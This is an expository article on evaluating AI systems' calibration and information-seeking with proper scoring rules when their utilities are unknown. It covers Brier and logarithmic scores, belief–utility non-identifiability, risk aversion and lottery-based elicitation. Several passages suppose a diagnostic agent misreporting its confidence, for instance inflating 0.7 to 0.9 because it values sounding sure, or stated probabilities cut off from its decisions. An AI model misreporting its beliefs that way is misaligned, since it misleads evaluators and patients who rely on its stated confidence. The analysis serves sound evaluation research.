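# Scoring the calibration and information-seeking of AI systems when their utilities are unknown

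## Beliefs, utilities and scores

Calibration is how closely a forecaster's stated probabilities match how often the events happen. For example, about 70% of the claims that a calibrated forecaster makes at 70% come true. Information-seeking is choosing which questions to ask before acting and when to stop asking. People who evaluate artificial intelligence (AI) systems want to grade both, since a system that works from partial evidence should know how sure it can be and look for what is missing. This is difficult because a stated confidence, a refusal or a question depends on both what the system takes to be probable and what it values. The evaluator (the person or procedure that grades the system) sees only the combined effect of the two.

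Much of the theory comes from meteorology and economics. Meteorologists devised scores to summarise how well probability forecasts had done, and economists adopted them to find out what people believe, as *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025) recounts. Economists typically assume that the people in their experiments prefer more money to less. Evaluators have no equally safe assumption about what an AI system prefers.

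### The diagnostic agent

An agent built on a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, might read a patient's record and have the option of asking the patient a question. It then diagnoses a disease, clears the patient, or defers the decision to a doctor. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes two possible reasons why such an agent would diagnose without asking anything. The agent may be overconfident and so see no need for a question, or its probabilities may be sound but it counts every question as a burden on the patient. Recalibration, which means correcting the agent's probabilities against past outcomes, would help only in the first case. In the second, the agent knows it is unsure and still prefers not to ask, so it needs different instructions or training about how much weight to give that burden.

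Models stop asking for information early. *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 language models on 20 difficult blood-cancer cases in three rounds, and the models had to request clinical information one item at a time. They obtained about 57% of the available information in the first two rounds, but only about 26% in the last, when molecular results that matter for treatment became available. Models that gathered more information were more accurate overall, with a correlation of 0.69. *Strong Reasoning Isn't Enough* (2026) tested ten models and found that diagnostic success fell by roughly 20% on average when the models had to collect the evidence themselves.

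Braitsch and colleagues blame premature closure (settling on a diagnosis too soon) and search satisficing (ending the search once a plausible explanation is found). Their data are also consistent with the other cause. The benchmark cancelled runs after too many wrong requests, and about a third of all requests were either invalid or aimed at results not yet available. A model with knowledge of this rule and the goal of finishing its case had a reason to make fewer requests. The team also annotated the written reasoning of 17 models and found errors in only 89 of 1,008 evaluations, which is fairly weak direct support for an explanation based on faulty reasoning.

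To keep the two causes apart, we need to define some terms. The state is the unknown fact that a probability is about, which here is whether the patient has the disease. The agent's belief is the probability of that state that its decisions actually depend on, if there is one. Its stated probability is the number it reports when asked. The belief and the stated probability can differ. Yamin and colleagues point out that a prompted probability may be text with no connection to anything else the model does, and that fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) could lead a model to state distorted numbers while its decisions depend on something else.

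Utility is a number for how much an agent values each outcome of each action, for example clearing a patient who turns out to be ill. A loss is its negative. In the standard account, an agent with belief p that the patient is ill works out, for each action a, the expected utility

p × u(a, ill) + (1 − p) × u(a, healthy)

and takes the action for which this is highest. Belief and utility enter as a product, which is the root of the evaluator's trouble.

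### How the costs of errors fix a threshold

Suppose the agent cannot defer, and that a correct decision has a loss of 0, a false alarm a loss of 1 and a missed case a loss of 4. Clearing the patient then has an expected loss of 4p, and diagnosing has an expected loss of 1 − p. The two are equal at p = 0.2, so the agent should diagnose from 20% upwards. This probability is the decision threshold. If a false alarm has loss F and a missed case has loss M, the threshold is F/(F + M). *Decision curve analysis revisited* derives the same formula from the loss of treating a healthy person and the profit of treating a sick one. The threshold depends only on the ratio of F to M, so multiplying both by ten changes no decision.

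An option to defer can replace the single threshold with two. If deferring carries a loss of 0.4 whatever the patient's condition, clearing has the lowest expected loss when the agent's probability of disease is below 10%, diagnosing has the lowest above 60%, and deferring is best in between. If the loss from deferring is 0.8 or more, the middle band disappears and the single threshold of 20% returns. An agent that defers often may therefore hold many intermediate probabilities, or it may assign only a small loss to deferring.

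The value of a question also depends on the threshold. The value of information is the expected gain in utility from deciding after an answer instead of before it. Suppose the agent can only diagnose or clear the patient, its threshold is 0.2, and its belief is 0.7. If no answer could bring the belief below 0.2, the agent will diagnose anyway, and the question has no value for the decision, even if it would reveal a lot about the disease. If the belief is instead 0.25 and an answer could lower it to 0.1, the question might save a healthy patient from a false diagnosis. It is then worth asking if the expected gain in utility is greater than the utility lost by asking. So an agent may also be right to ask nothing, and an evaluator who counts unasked questions as faults is assuming something about the agent's utilities.

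Inferring utilities from actions is harder than inferring actions from utilities. We can infer from a diagnosis only that the belief was above the threshold, and a belief of 0.3 with a threshold of 0.2 leads to the same diagnosis as a belief of 0.9 with a threshold of 0.5.

### The Brier and logarithmic scores

The evaluator can instead ask the system for a probability, but then needs a rule for grading it once the truth is known, and a poorly designed rule encourages gaming. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) describes this problem at the United States Weather Bureau. Forecasters could ignore the scoring system, or they could choose their forecasts to suit it by "hedging" or "playing the system", since working out which forecast would score well was often easier than analysing the weather. Brier wanted a score that would not influence forecasters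 in any undesirable way.

For a yes-or-no state, the Brier loss is

(report − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if not. Brier's own formula adds up the squared errors for every class, rain and no rain alike, so that it runs from 0 to 2 and comes to twice this figure.

Suppose the agent's belief is 0.7. If it reports 0.7, its loss is 0.3² = 0.09 with probability 0.7 and 0.7² = 0.49 with probability 0.3, so its expected loss is 0.21. If it reports 0.9, the two losses are 0.01 and 0.81, and the expected loss is 0.25. Bröcker and Smith (2006), in *Scoring Probabilistic Forecasts*, show that the expected Brier loss of any report is the expected loss of the honest report plus the squared distance between the two reports. Here that is 0.21 + 0.2² = 0.25. The extra term is the same whether the agent reports too high or too low by a given amount, and it is zero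 only for the honest report.

The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability reported for the actual outcome. As a loss, with the sign reversed, it is −log(report) if the patient is ill and −log(1 − report) if not. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, trace it back at least to the statistician I. J. Good in 1952. It differs most from the Brier loss at the extremes, where a report of 100% that turns out false has a Brier loss of 1 and an infinite logarithmic loss.

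Both are proper scoring rules, which means that no report has a better expected score than one that equals the belief. They are also strictly proper, which means that every other report has a worse expected score. Absolute error and zero-one loss are plausible alternatives, but neither is strictly proper. Absolute error is the distance between the report and the outcome. Zero-one loss is 1 if the report is on the wrong side of 50% and 0 otherwise. The table gives the expected losses for an agent whose belief is 0.7, using natural logarithms.

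| Report | Brier | Logarithmic | Absolute error | Zero-one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.22 | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.30 |
| 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.61 | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.76 | 0.34 | 0.30 |
| 1.0 | 0.30 | infinite | 0.30 | 0.30 |

An agent that is 70% sure minimizes its expected absolute error by reporting 1.0. Absolute error is the counterpart of what Gneiting and Raftery call the linear score, which they reject for forecasts of continuous quantities "despite its intuitive appeal". Zero-one loss, the usual measure of accuracy, has a milder defect, since an honest agent does as well as possible but would do equally well by exaggerating. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) classes this loss as proper but not strictly proper, because it depends only on which side of one threshold the forecast falls.

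A good Brier score requires more than calibration. In Brier's example of ten forecasts, it rained three times. A forecaster who said 30% every time would have been perfectly calibrated and would have scored 0.42 on his two-sided scale, where lower is better. The actual forecasts, which varied, scored 0.19. Gneiting and Raftery call the concentration of the forecasts sharpness, and describe the aim of forecasting as making the sharpest forecasts that are still calibrated. Sharpness is not enough without calibration. Brier also tabulated a longer series of 85 rain forecasts, in which rain followed no more than half of those at 80% or above, and he concluded that the forecaster should adjust his scale.

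### Two jobs and two utilities

Gneiting and Raftery distinguish two uses of scores. Evaluation measures how good the forecasts are, and elicitation gives the forecaster a reason to be careful and honest. The two are easy to confuse because proper scores can be used for both.

Measuring forecasts with a proper score requires no assumption about what the forecaster wants, or that it wants anything. Bröcker and Smith argue for proper scores without appealing to honesty. They point out that an improper score can rank a wrong forecast above the distribution that the outcomes come from. This argument applies to people, weather models and the diagnostic agent. An evaluator can compare the agent's stated probabilities with the patients' later test results, however the agent produced those probabilities.

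Murphy (1993), in *What is a good forecast?*, distinguished three ways a weather forecast can be good. It has consistency if it matches the forecaster's own judgment, quality if it matches the observations, and value if decision makers benefit from it. An agent's forecasts can be consistent but poor in quality, for example when it honestly reports a belief of 0.9 in cases that turn out positive 70% of the time. Quality and value can also differ, because value depends on the decision makers' utilities rather than the forecaster's.

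The user of a forecast decides how bad each kind of error is. Vickers, Cronin and colleagues (2008), in *Extensions to decision curve analysis*, discuss men deciding whether to have a biopsy for prostate cancer. A man who would accept a biopsy only if his risk of cancer were at least 20% regards a missed cancer as four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. A very risk-averse man might accept one at 10%. Few would wait for a risk of 50%, which would mean regarding the two errors as equally bad. Vickers and colleagues suggest 10–40% as one estimate of the range of thresholds. A developer who supplies one risk model to all these men does not know which threshold each will use.

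A proper score for a yes-or-no event amounts to a weighted sum of losses across users who act at different probability thresholds, according to a 1989 theorem of Schervish that Gneiting and Raftery restate. Evaluators who choose a proper score therefore also choose how to weight these users, whether or not they have thought about it. If a user with threshold q has a loss of 1 − q for a missed case and q for a false alarm, the Brier loss is twice the average loss over users whose thresholds are spread evenly from 0 to 1. The logarithmic score puts much more weight on users with thresholds near 0 or 1.

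The even spread of thresholds is a poor fit for the men facing a biopsy. If the true risk is 70%, a report of 90% adds 0.04 to the expected Brier loss but harms nobody with a threshold between 10% and 40%, because all of them would have the biopsy on either number. If the true risk is 30%, a report of 10% also adds 0.04, but a man with a threshold of 20% wrongly goes without a biopsy. The score is a sound measure of distance from the truth in both cases, but only somebody who knows the user's threshold can say how much the error harms him.

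The system's own utility is also unknown, which matters for elicitation. A proper score gives a forecaster a reason to be honest only if the forecaster wants a good score. Experimenters can pay people according to their scores and assume that they want the money. Yamin and colleagues consider it hard to justify any specific utility for a language model, and hard to offer a model a credible incentive in a simulation. Telling a model that its answer will receive a Brier score may influence what it writes, but does not make a good score the model's goal.

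Suppose the diagnostic agent cares about its Brier loss but also values sounding sure, so that a report of r earns it a bonus of 0.4r. If its belief is 0.7, its expected loss net of the bonus is 0.21 + (r − 0.7)² − 0.4r. This is lowest at r = 0.9, so the agent reports 0.9. Over many patients, the evaluator will find that the agent's 90% claims come true 70% of the time, which is also what the evaluator would find if the agent were honestly reporting a belief of 0.9.

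## Why an unknown utility hides a system's beliefs

An evaluator who distrusts an agent's reported probability of 0.9 cannot recover its actual belief from its choices alone, however many are on record. If the evaluator may also adjust the agent's utility, any belief strictly between 0 and 1 explains those choices equally well. Tsakas (2021), in *Identification of misreported beliefs*, calls this problem well known among theorists but often overlooked in practice, and gives a short proof for two states.

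### Two agents that always choose alike

Let p be the diagnostic agent's belief that the patient is ill, and let u(a, ill) and u(a, healthy) be its utilities for an action a. Take any other probability q strictly between 0 and 1, and define a new utility v by rescaling u in each state:

v(a, ill) = (p/q) × u(a, ill)

v(a, healthy) = ((1 − p)/(1 − q)) × u(a, healthy)

Now imagine a second agent with belief q and utility v. Its expected utility for the action a is

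q × v(a, ill) + (1 − q) × v(a, healthy) = p × u(a, ill) + (1 − p) × u(a, healthy)

because q cancels in the first term and 1 − q cancels in the second. The right-hand side is the first agent's expected utility. The two agents therefore value every action equally and make the same choice from any list of actions, however long.

Suppose the first agent has a belief of 0.3 that the patient is ill and the losses used earlier, 4 for a missed case and 1 for a false alarm. Its expected loss is 1.2 if it clears the patient and 0.7 if it diagnoses. A second agent with a belief of 0.6, a loss of 2 for a missed case and a loss of 1.75 for a false alarm has the same expected losses. Both agents diagnose, although the first thinks the patient is probably healthy and the second thinks the patient is probably ill. Their thresholds for diagnosing also differ, at 0.2 and about 0.47.

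New evidence does not help us tell the two agents apart. If a test result is three times as likely in ill patients as in healthy ones, Bayes' rule (the standard rule for updating a probability) multiplies each agent's odds that the patient is ill by three, and they keep making the same choices. The questions they ask are ambiguous in the same way.

### State-independence as a convention

The second agent looks contrived because its loss from deferring to a doctor depends on the patient's condition. If the first agent loses 0.4 by deferring, whether the patient is ill or healthy, the second must lose 0.2 when the patient is ill and 0.7 when the patient is healthy. Economists usually rule out such agents by assuming state-independent utility, where a given reward or penalty is worth the same in every state. Under this assumption, only one belief fits the choices.

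Karni (1996), in *Probabilities and Beliefs*, argued that this assumption is a tacit convention. The statistician Leonard Savage derived subjective probabilities from axioms of rational choice, but those axioms do not imply the assumption, so the probabilities derived from a person's choices need not represent what the person believes. Tsakas adds that choices can show whether some state-independent utility fits an agent, but not whether that utility is the agent's own.

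Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane showed in 1990 that the same choices can fit more than one belief, using two currencies whose exchange rate depends on the state. In a simple version of their example, an agent receives dollars but cares only about yen, and a dollar buys twice as many yen if a certain event occurs. The agent's belief in the event is 0.6. A dollar paid if the event occurs is worth 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 to it, and a dollar paid otherwise is worth 0.4. Those values are in the ratio 3 to 1, as they would be for an agent with a belief of 0.75 that cared only about dollars. From the same choices, an evaluator who treats the dollar's value as constant will infer a belief of 0.75, and one who treats the yen's value as constant will infer 0.6. Schervish and his co-authors concluded that the "unique" probability in the standard theory is unique only relative to a choice of which rewards count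 as constant.

Two other papers address this problem in the practice of asking for probabilities. *Separating Probability Elicitation from Utilities* (Kadane and Winkler, 1988; included in a later book by Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld, 1999) shows that an expert's answers can depend on what the expert stands to gain or lose from the event, apart from any payment for answering. *The impossibility of experimental elicitation of subjective probabilities* (Karni and Safra, 1995) concludes that experiments cannot elicit subjective probabilities. Tsakas cites both papers to support the point that a scoring rule cannot identify a belief without further assumptions about utility.

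The proof above covers every possible choice, including the choice of what to report under a scoring rule. Each possible report gives the agent one reward if the event occurs and another if it does not, so choosing a report means choosing a pair of rewards.

Theorists can recover the belief if they have other kinds of data. Tsakas lists several, including hypothetical choices with stated probabilities, comparisons between rewards in different states, and situations in which the agent can influence the event. Karni and Schmeidler, in *On the Uniqueness of Subjective Probabilities*, instead accept that many probabilities fit and offer an economic reason for selecting one as the subjective probability.

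### Which scores make honesty optimal

Proper scoring rules still have a precise guarantee, which holds for an agent that values the score in the right way. For a yes-or-no event, let S(r, 1) be the score for a report r if the event occurs and S(r, 0) the score if it does not, with higher scores better. An agent with belief p has the expected score

p × S(r, 1) + (1 − p) × S(r, 0)

For a fixed report, the expected score is a straight line when plotted against the belief p. Honesty is optimal if, at every p, the line for the report p is at least as high as all the other lines. The upper edge of a collection of straight lines is convex, meaning it curves upwards like a bowl. Under a proper rule, an honest agent's expected score, G(p), follows this upper edge, so it is a convex function of the agent's belief.

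This also works in reverse. Start with any smooth convex function G, draw its tangent at the point r, and read off the height of the tangent at each end:

S(r, 1) = G(r) + (1 − r) × G′(r)

S(r, 0) = G(r) − r × G′(r)

Here G′(r) is the slope of G at r. A tangent to a convex curve never rises above the curve, so no report can have a higher expected score than the honest one. If G is strictly convex (it has no straight stretches), each tangent touches the curve at only one point and the rule is strictly proper. If G has a corner at r, G′(r) can be the slope of any line that touches the curve there and never rises above it.

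McCarthy stated a version of this characterisation in 1956, and Hendrickson and Buehler generalised it using convex analysis in *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasters* (1971). *A Penny for Your Thoughts* (Schlag, Tremewan and van der Weele, 2014), a survey of ways to elicit beliefs, credits Savage (1971) with the form for a single event.

If the reward is 1 minus the Brier loss, then G(p) = 1 − p(1 − p). An honest agent with a belief of 0.7 expects 0.79. The tangent for a report of 0.9 runs from 0.19 at p = 0 to 0.99 at p = 1, and is 0.75 at p = 0.7. The 0.04 difference is the same penalty for exaggeration as before. In general, the more sharply G curves around the agent's belief, the more the agent loses by misreporting.

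The theorem shows that honest reporting maximizes the agent's expected score, but the agent maximizes its expected utility, so the evaluator can't conclude from the theorem alone that the agent will be honest. The same report maximizes both if utility is linear in the score, meaning a constant plus a positive multiple of the score. If utility is not linear, the agent's best report can be dishonest even though the scoring rule is proper.

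### Distortion by risk aversion

A risk-averse agent prefers a certain reward to a gamble with the same expected reward. Suppose its utility is the square root of the reward, the reward is 1 minus the Brier loss, and its belief is 0.8. It chooses r to maximize

0.8 × √(1 − (1 − r)²) + 0.2 × √(1 − r²)

The maximum is at r ≈ 0.74. An honest report would earn a reward of 0.96 if the event occurs and 0.36 if it does not. A report of 0.74 would earn roughly 0.93 or 0.45. The agent gives up a little expected reward (0.836 instead of 0.84) to improve its worst outcome.

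A general formula explains the size of the shift. Raising the report slightly increases the reward in proportion to 1 − r if the event occurs, and reduces it in proportion to r if it does not. At the best report the expected gain in utility equals the expected loss, which gives

r/(1 − r) = p/(1 − p) × m₁/m₀

where m₁ is the marginal utility of reward (the utility of a little more of it) if the event occurs, and m₀ is the marginal utility if it does not. The formula holds for any smooth, strictly proper rule when the best report is not 0 or 1. In the example, the agent already has a large reward if the event occurs, so a little more is worth only about 0.7 times as much to it there as in the other state. Its belief has odds of 4 and its report has odds of about 2.8.

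*Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (Liu and Saona, 2026) gives an example in which an analyst is paid 100 × (1 − Brier loss) for a forecast. The analyst believes that a project has a 75% chance of success. Reporting 75% pays 93.75 if the project succeeds and 43.75 if it fails, for an expected payment of 81.25. Reporting 50% pays 75 either way, and a sufficiently risk-averse analyst would prefer that certain payment.

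A taste for risk has the opposite effect. Winkler and Murphy found in 1970 that, for particular utility functions, risk-seeking agents report very sharp distributions and risk-averse agents report nearly uniform ones, according to *Tailored proper scoring rules elicit decision weights*. If utility is the square of the reward in the Brier example, the agent reports 100% whenever its belief is two thirds or higher. Even an evaluator who knew this utility exactly could not recover the belief from that report.

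Schlag and colleagues cite experiments in which people moved their reports away from the extremes, as risk aversion predicts. The philosopher Frank Ramsey suggested in 1926 that small payments would reduce such distortions. Kadane and Winkler showed that an expert with no other stake in the event reports honestly in the limit as the payments shrink to zero. Their result assumes that utility is almost linear over a small range, which is reasonable for somebody who adds a small payment to existing wealth. The assumption fails for the square-root agent above, which starts with no wealth. Cutting all its rewards by a factor of 1,000 multiplies all its utilities by the same constant, so it still reports 0.74.

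Liu and Saona also ask which scoring rules are proper at every level of risk aversion, for agents with exponential utility (a standard form in which an agent's wealth does not affect its attitude to risk). Leaving aside reports of complete certainty, they find only rules that ignore the report, and rules that pay a fixed higher amount if the state reported as more likely occurs and a fixed lower amount otherwise. The second kind is essentially zero-one loss, which does not penalise exaggeration. Paying in lottery tickets, so that the report changes only the chance of winning a fixed prize, can avoid this restriction.

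### Distortion by state-dependent utility

An agent can also value the same reward differently depending on what turns out to be true. Suppose its utility is linear in the reward, but a reward is worth twice as much to it if the event occurs. Its belief is 0.6, and it maximizes

0.6 × 2 × (1 − (1 − r)²) + 0.4 × (1 − r²)

The weights are 1.2 and 0.4, so the best report is 1.2/(1.2 + 0.4) = 0.75. The formula above gives the same answer, since odds of 1.5 multiplied by 2 are odds of 3. The agent behaves exactly like an honest agent with a belief of 0.75. Replacing the Brier score with the logarithmic score, or any other strictly proper rule, would not change either agent's report.

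The distortion from state-dependent utility is harder to detect than risk aversion. An experimenter can measure a person's attitude to risk with dice or coloured chips, whose probabilities are known, and then correct the person's other reports. Dice can't measure state-dependent utility, because the reward's extra value is tied to the particular event being predicted. Rewarding people with lottery tickets doesn't remove the problem either, as Tsakas notes, because the prize itself may be worth more in one state than in the other.

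Tsakas gives the example of Democrats and Republicans, who state very different probabilities for politically charged events such as an election result. They may really disagree, or they may have similar beliefs and exaggerate in their own party's favor because they care who wins. Most people also say that they drive better than average, and some may say so to protect their self-image rather than because they believe it. The difference matters to an insurer, since drivers who really overestimate themselves may take more risks.

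### When an outside stake is harmless

It does not follow that an agent must be indifferent to the event. Suppose the diagnostic agent cares about the patient and assigns a loss of 100 to the patient being ill, in addition to whatever it gains from the score. With a belief of 0.6, its expected utility is

−60 + expected score

The −60 is the same for every report, so the agent still does best by reporting 0.6, no matter how large the stake is.

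For the stake not to affect the report, it must add a constant to utility in each state, without changing what the reward is worth there, and the report must not affect whether the event occurs. The second condition fails if, for example, a doctor reads the forecast and acts in time to change the outcome. The bonus for sounding sure in the earlier example was also added to utility, but it depended on the report, so it moved the report from 0.7 to 0.9.

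The first condition can fail even for an agent whose attitude to money is the same in every state. Suppose an agent believes an event has probability 0.6, its utility is the square root of its total wealth, and its only wealth is its reward. It reports about 0.58. If it also receives 3 units from another source when the event occurs, it reports about 0.42, because it uses the score to insure against the event not occurring, which would leave it worse off. The evaluator would wrongly conclude that the agent thinks the event is unlikely. Kadane and Winkler found that outside stakes don't distort the results if utility is linear in money, but can distort all three methods they studied if it isn't. Those methods were scoring rules, lotteries and promissory notes, where somebody names a price for a note that pays out if the event occurs.

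The table shows the best reports for two beliefs when the reward is 1 minus the Brier loss.

| What the agent values | Report at belief 0.6 | Report at belief 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| The reward, linearly | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| The reward, plus a separate stake in the event | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| The square root of the reward | 0.58 | 0.74 |
| The square of the reward | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| The reward, doubled if the event occurs | 0.75 | 0.89 |
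| The reward, doubled if it does not occur | 0.43 | 0.67 |

A report of 0.8 could come from an honest agent with a belief of 0.8 or from a risk-seeking agent with a belief of 0.6.

### What an AI system might value

Economists and statisticians derived these results for people who receive money, whereas an AI system may not value its score at all. Such a system might still report its belief, perhaps because training made honest reporting a habit, but the evaluator would need separate evidence that it does.

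Even under a proper scoring rule, an agent that gives the score little weight is easily swayed by anything else it values. For example, if the agent with a belief of 0.7 and a bonus of 0.4r for sounding sure multiplies its Brier loss by a weight w, its best report is r = 0.7 + 0.2/w, up to a maximum of 1. With a weight of 10 it reports 0.72, and with any weight below two thirds it reports 1. An agent that wanted a bad score under the same rule would report 0 whenever its belief was above 0.5.

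A further difficulty is that the proof assumes the agent has a belief and a utility. Tsakas states this assumption openly, and it is commonly made about people. It is less safe for a language model, whose stated probabilities may have no connection to its decisions.

Distorted reports can still contain some information about the agent's beliefs. If the diagnostic agent values its reward twice as much when a patient is ill, and this multiplier is the same for every patient, it doubles the odds of illness in all its reports. The patients stay in the same order, from least to most likely to be ill, so the evaluator can use that order without knowing the multiplier. The evaluator can't rely on the order if the multiplier varies between patients, for instance because the agent cares more about finding illness in children.

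### Whether the assumption is good enough in practice

Many experimenters know about these problems and still assume state-independent utility, which Tsakas calls the "practically oriented" approach. This is reasonable because scoring rules are simple to use, and the methods that avoid the assumption need large amounts of data that are hard to collect. It is also hard to see why ten euros should be worth more to a student in a laboratory if the chip drawn from a bag is red.

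Small departures from the assumption also change the reports very little. If a reward is worth 1.1 times as much when the event occurs, no report moves by more than about 2.4 percentage points. A factor of 1.5 can move a report by up to about 10 points, and a factor of 2 by up to about 17. The assumption is good enough if the evaluator has some reason to think that the factor is close to 1. Choices between rewards cannot provide that reason, because any factor fits them equally well once the belief is adjusted to match.

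In some experiments with people, the distortion has been large. In *Belief Elicitation When More Than Money Matters*, Benoit, Dubra and Romagnoli measured people's beliefs about their own performance using matching probabilities, a method in which people compare a bet on themselves with a lottery whose odds they know. In theory this gives people a reason to be honest, but the subjects reported beliefs 18% higher than their true ones because a higher report gave them more control over the result. Benoit and colleagues attribute at least 68% of the apparent overconfidence to motives other than money, which an experimenter who assumed that only money mattered would have mistaken for an error of belief.

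The assumption is even harder to justify for AI systems. It is plausible for people partly because experimenters can choose events that the subjects do not care about. An evaluator of the diagnostic agent cannot do this, because the event is the illness the agent is meant to diagnose. If its developers trained it on feedback that punished missed cancers more than false alarms, it might have learned to value success more when the patient is ill, but nobody could tell this from its reports alone. State-independence is easier to accept for questions about coin tosses or the lengths of rivers, if the system values the score at all. However, good results on those questions would not show that its reports about patients are honest, because the agent may care whether a patient is ill and not care how long a river is.

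## Elicitation methods that assume less about the utility

Economists have several ways to elicit probabilities that require knowing less about the agent's utility than an ordinary scoring rule does. Most deal with the agent's attitude to risk. Few deal with rewards that are worth more in one state than in another, and these are either very expensive or show only whether a report is too high or too low.

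### Correcting for attitude to risk

*A Truth Serum for Non-Bayesians* (Offerman, Sonnemans and colleagues, 2009) proposes keeping the scoring rule and correcting the reports afterwards. The evaluator first asks for reports about events with known probabilities, such as drawing a red ball from an urn with eight red balls out of ten. The square-root agent from the previous section would report 0.74 for this urn. If it later reports 0.74 for a disease, the evaluator infers a belief of 0.8.

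The agent's best report under this method may differ from its belief, but the evaluator can correct for this without knowing the utility function. The method assumes that the agent treats a bet on the disease just as it treats a bet on the urn, which rules out state-dependent utility. It also requires the agent to give a different report for each belief. The risk-seeking agent that reports 100% for every belief above two thirds fails this condition, and so do many people whose beliefs are near 50%. According to *Lossed in translation*, the 93 subjects studied by Offerman and colleagues reported exactly one half 15.3% of the time, more than three times as often as they should have.

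*Comonotonic Proper Scoring Rules to Measure Ambiguity and Subjective Beliefs* (Kothiyal, Spinu and Wakker, 2011) explains this with a theory in which pessimistic people give too much weight to the worse outcome. Suppose someone gives an event a weight of 0.45 when the better reward depends on it happening, and gives its complement a weight of 0.35 when the better reward depends on it not happening. If the reward is 1 minus the Brier loss, a report of 0.5 earns 0.75 for certain. A report of 0.6 earns 0.84 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, which this person values at 0.45 × 0.84 + 0.55 × 0.64 = 0.73. A report of 0.4 reverses those rewards, so its value is 0.35 × 0.84 + 0.65 × 0.64 = 0.71. This person therefore reports 0.5, as would anyone whose two weights are both below one half.

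Kothiyal and colleagues solve this by adding a fixed amount to the reward if the event occurs, so that the event always brings the better outcome. With an extra reward of 1, the person in the example would report 0.45, and people with different weights would give different reports. The evaluator can correct these reports as before, but must first collect enough reports on known probabilities from each agent.

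An evaluator who knows the agent's utility function can change the payment instead. If utility is the square root of the reward, the evaluator can pay the square of the usual score. The square and the square root cancel, so honesty is optimal again. Liu and Saona study this approach for exponential utility, where a payment z has utility −e^(−θz) and θ measures risk aversion. They show that a rule is proper for such an agent exactly when the utilities of the payments form a proper score, so the earlier construction from tangents still works if we apply it to utilities.

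### Paying a risk-averse agent to find out more

A scoring rule that makes honesty optimal may still give the agent little reason to learn anything. Suppose the diagnostic agent thinks a disease has probability 0.5, and a test is equally likely to move this to 0.75 or 0.25. If the agent is risk-neutral and its reward is 1 minus the Brier loss, it expects 0.75 without the test and about 0.81 with it, so it would give up at most about 0.06 of reward for the test. If the reward is instead 1 for a report on the correct side of 50% and 0 otherwise, the agent expects 0.5 without the test and 0.75 with it, so it would give up as much as 0.25.

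Liu and Saona look for the rule that makes this amount as large as possible when every payment must lie between 0 and 1. For a yes-or-no event, they find that the agent needs only two options, one for reports below the prior (the probability before the test) and one for reports above it. With a prior of 0.2 and a risk-neutral agent, one optimal rule works as follows:

| Report | Payment if ill | Payment if healthy |
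|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.2 or above | 1 | 0.75 |

Both options have an expected payment of 0.8 under the prior, and any evidence makes one of them better. The best payments depend on the prior and on θ, but not on how informative the test is. With more than two states, the agent chooses from a menu of bets, and the evaluator caps each bet's expected utility under the prior.

Risk aversion can strengthen or weaken the incentive to learn. In the example with a prior of 0.5, the most the agent would give up rises from 0.25 to about 0.26 when θ is about 0.7, then falls towards zero as θ becomes very large.

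However, the reports become coarse. An agent with a belief of 0.75 has no reason to report 0.75 rather than 0.6 or 0.9, so an evaluator who also wants precise probabilities must accept that the agent will have a weaker incentive to learn. The evaluator must also know θ and the prior.

Liu and Saona interpret each of their optimal payments as the certain amount that the agent values as highly as a lottery ticket for a prize of 1, where a risk-neutral rule determines the chance of winning. The evaluator needs to know θ to calculate that amount, but could give the agent the ticket without knowing θ.

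### Paying in chances of a prize

Hossain and Okui's binarized scoring rule, published in 2013, gives the agent a chance of winning one fixed prize that depends on the probability r it reports. The chance is 1 − (1 − r)² if the event occurs and 1 − r² if it does not. To produce these chances, the evaluator can draw two random numbers between 0 and 1. The agent wins unless both numbers are above r when the event occurs, or both are below r when it does not.

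If L is the utility of losing and W the utility of winning, the expected utility of any report is

L + (W − L) × (overall chance of winning)

The agent can only win or lose, so its attitude to intermediate amounts is irrelevant. If it prefers winning, it maximizes its chance of winning, which is a proper score. The square-root agent with a belief of 0.8 now reports 0.8, because that gives it an 84% chance of the prize, while its old report of 0.74 would give it 83.6%. Sandroni and Shmaya describe the general principle of paying the larger of two rewards with probability proportional to a proper score. Harrison, Martínez-Correa and Swarthout (2012), in *Eliciting Subjective Probabilities with Binary Lotteries*, found evidence that this procedure leads people to report as if their utility were linear.

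The matching-probability method also uses a single prize. The agent states the number r for which it would be indifferent between a lottery ticket that wins the prize with probability r and a bet that pays the prize if the patient is ill. The evaluator then draws a number x at random between 0 and 1. If x is below r, the agent gets the bet. Otherwise, it gets a ticket that wins with probability x. Karni described a version of this method in 2009, and *Non-Distortionary Belief Elicitation* (Pęski and Stewart, 2025) uses a similar random draw.

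Suppose the agent's belief is 0.7 and it reports 0.7. If the draw is 0.45, it gets the bet, which it prefers to a 45% ticket. If the draw is 0.85, it gets an 85% ticket, which it prefers to the bet. If it had reported 0.9 and the draw were 0.8, it would get the bet and miss the better 80% ticket. If it had reported 0.5 and the draw were 0.6, it would get a 60% ticket and miss the bet, which it prefers. With belief p and report r, its overall chance of winning is rp + (1 − r²)/2, which is 74.5% for the honest report and 72.5% for either of the others.

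Both methods assume that the agent wants the prize, that it can combine the chances correctly, and that W − L is the same in both states. If the agent values the prize twice as much when the patient is ill, it will still report a believed 0.6 probability of illness as 0.75.

### When people knew the incentives

People often fail to combine the chances correctly. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2020), in *Belief Elicitation*, tested the binarized rule on 299 undergraduates in Pittsburgh. In each of ten rounds, a random draw selected a red or a blue urn, and participants saw the chance that it was the red one, such as 8 in 10. They were first asked to report that chance, so the experimenters knew the honest answer. All participants read that reporting their most accurate guess would give them the best chance of winning the $8 prize, but five groups received different details about the payments.

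| What participants learned about the payments | False reports |
|---|---|
| Rule and exact winning chances for every possible report | 41.5% |
| The same, plus a calculator for the overall chance of winning | 32.5% |
| A verbal description of the rule, without the exact chances | 24.5% |
| No details of the rule | 20.6% |
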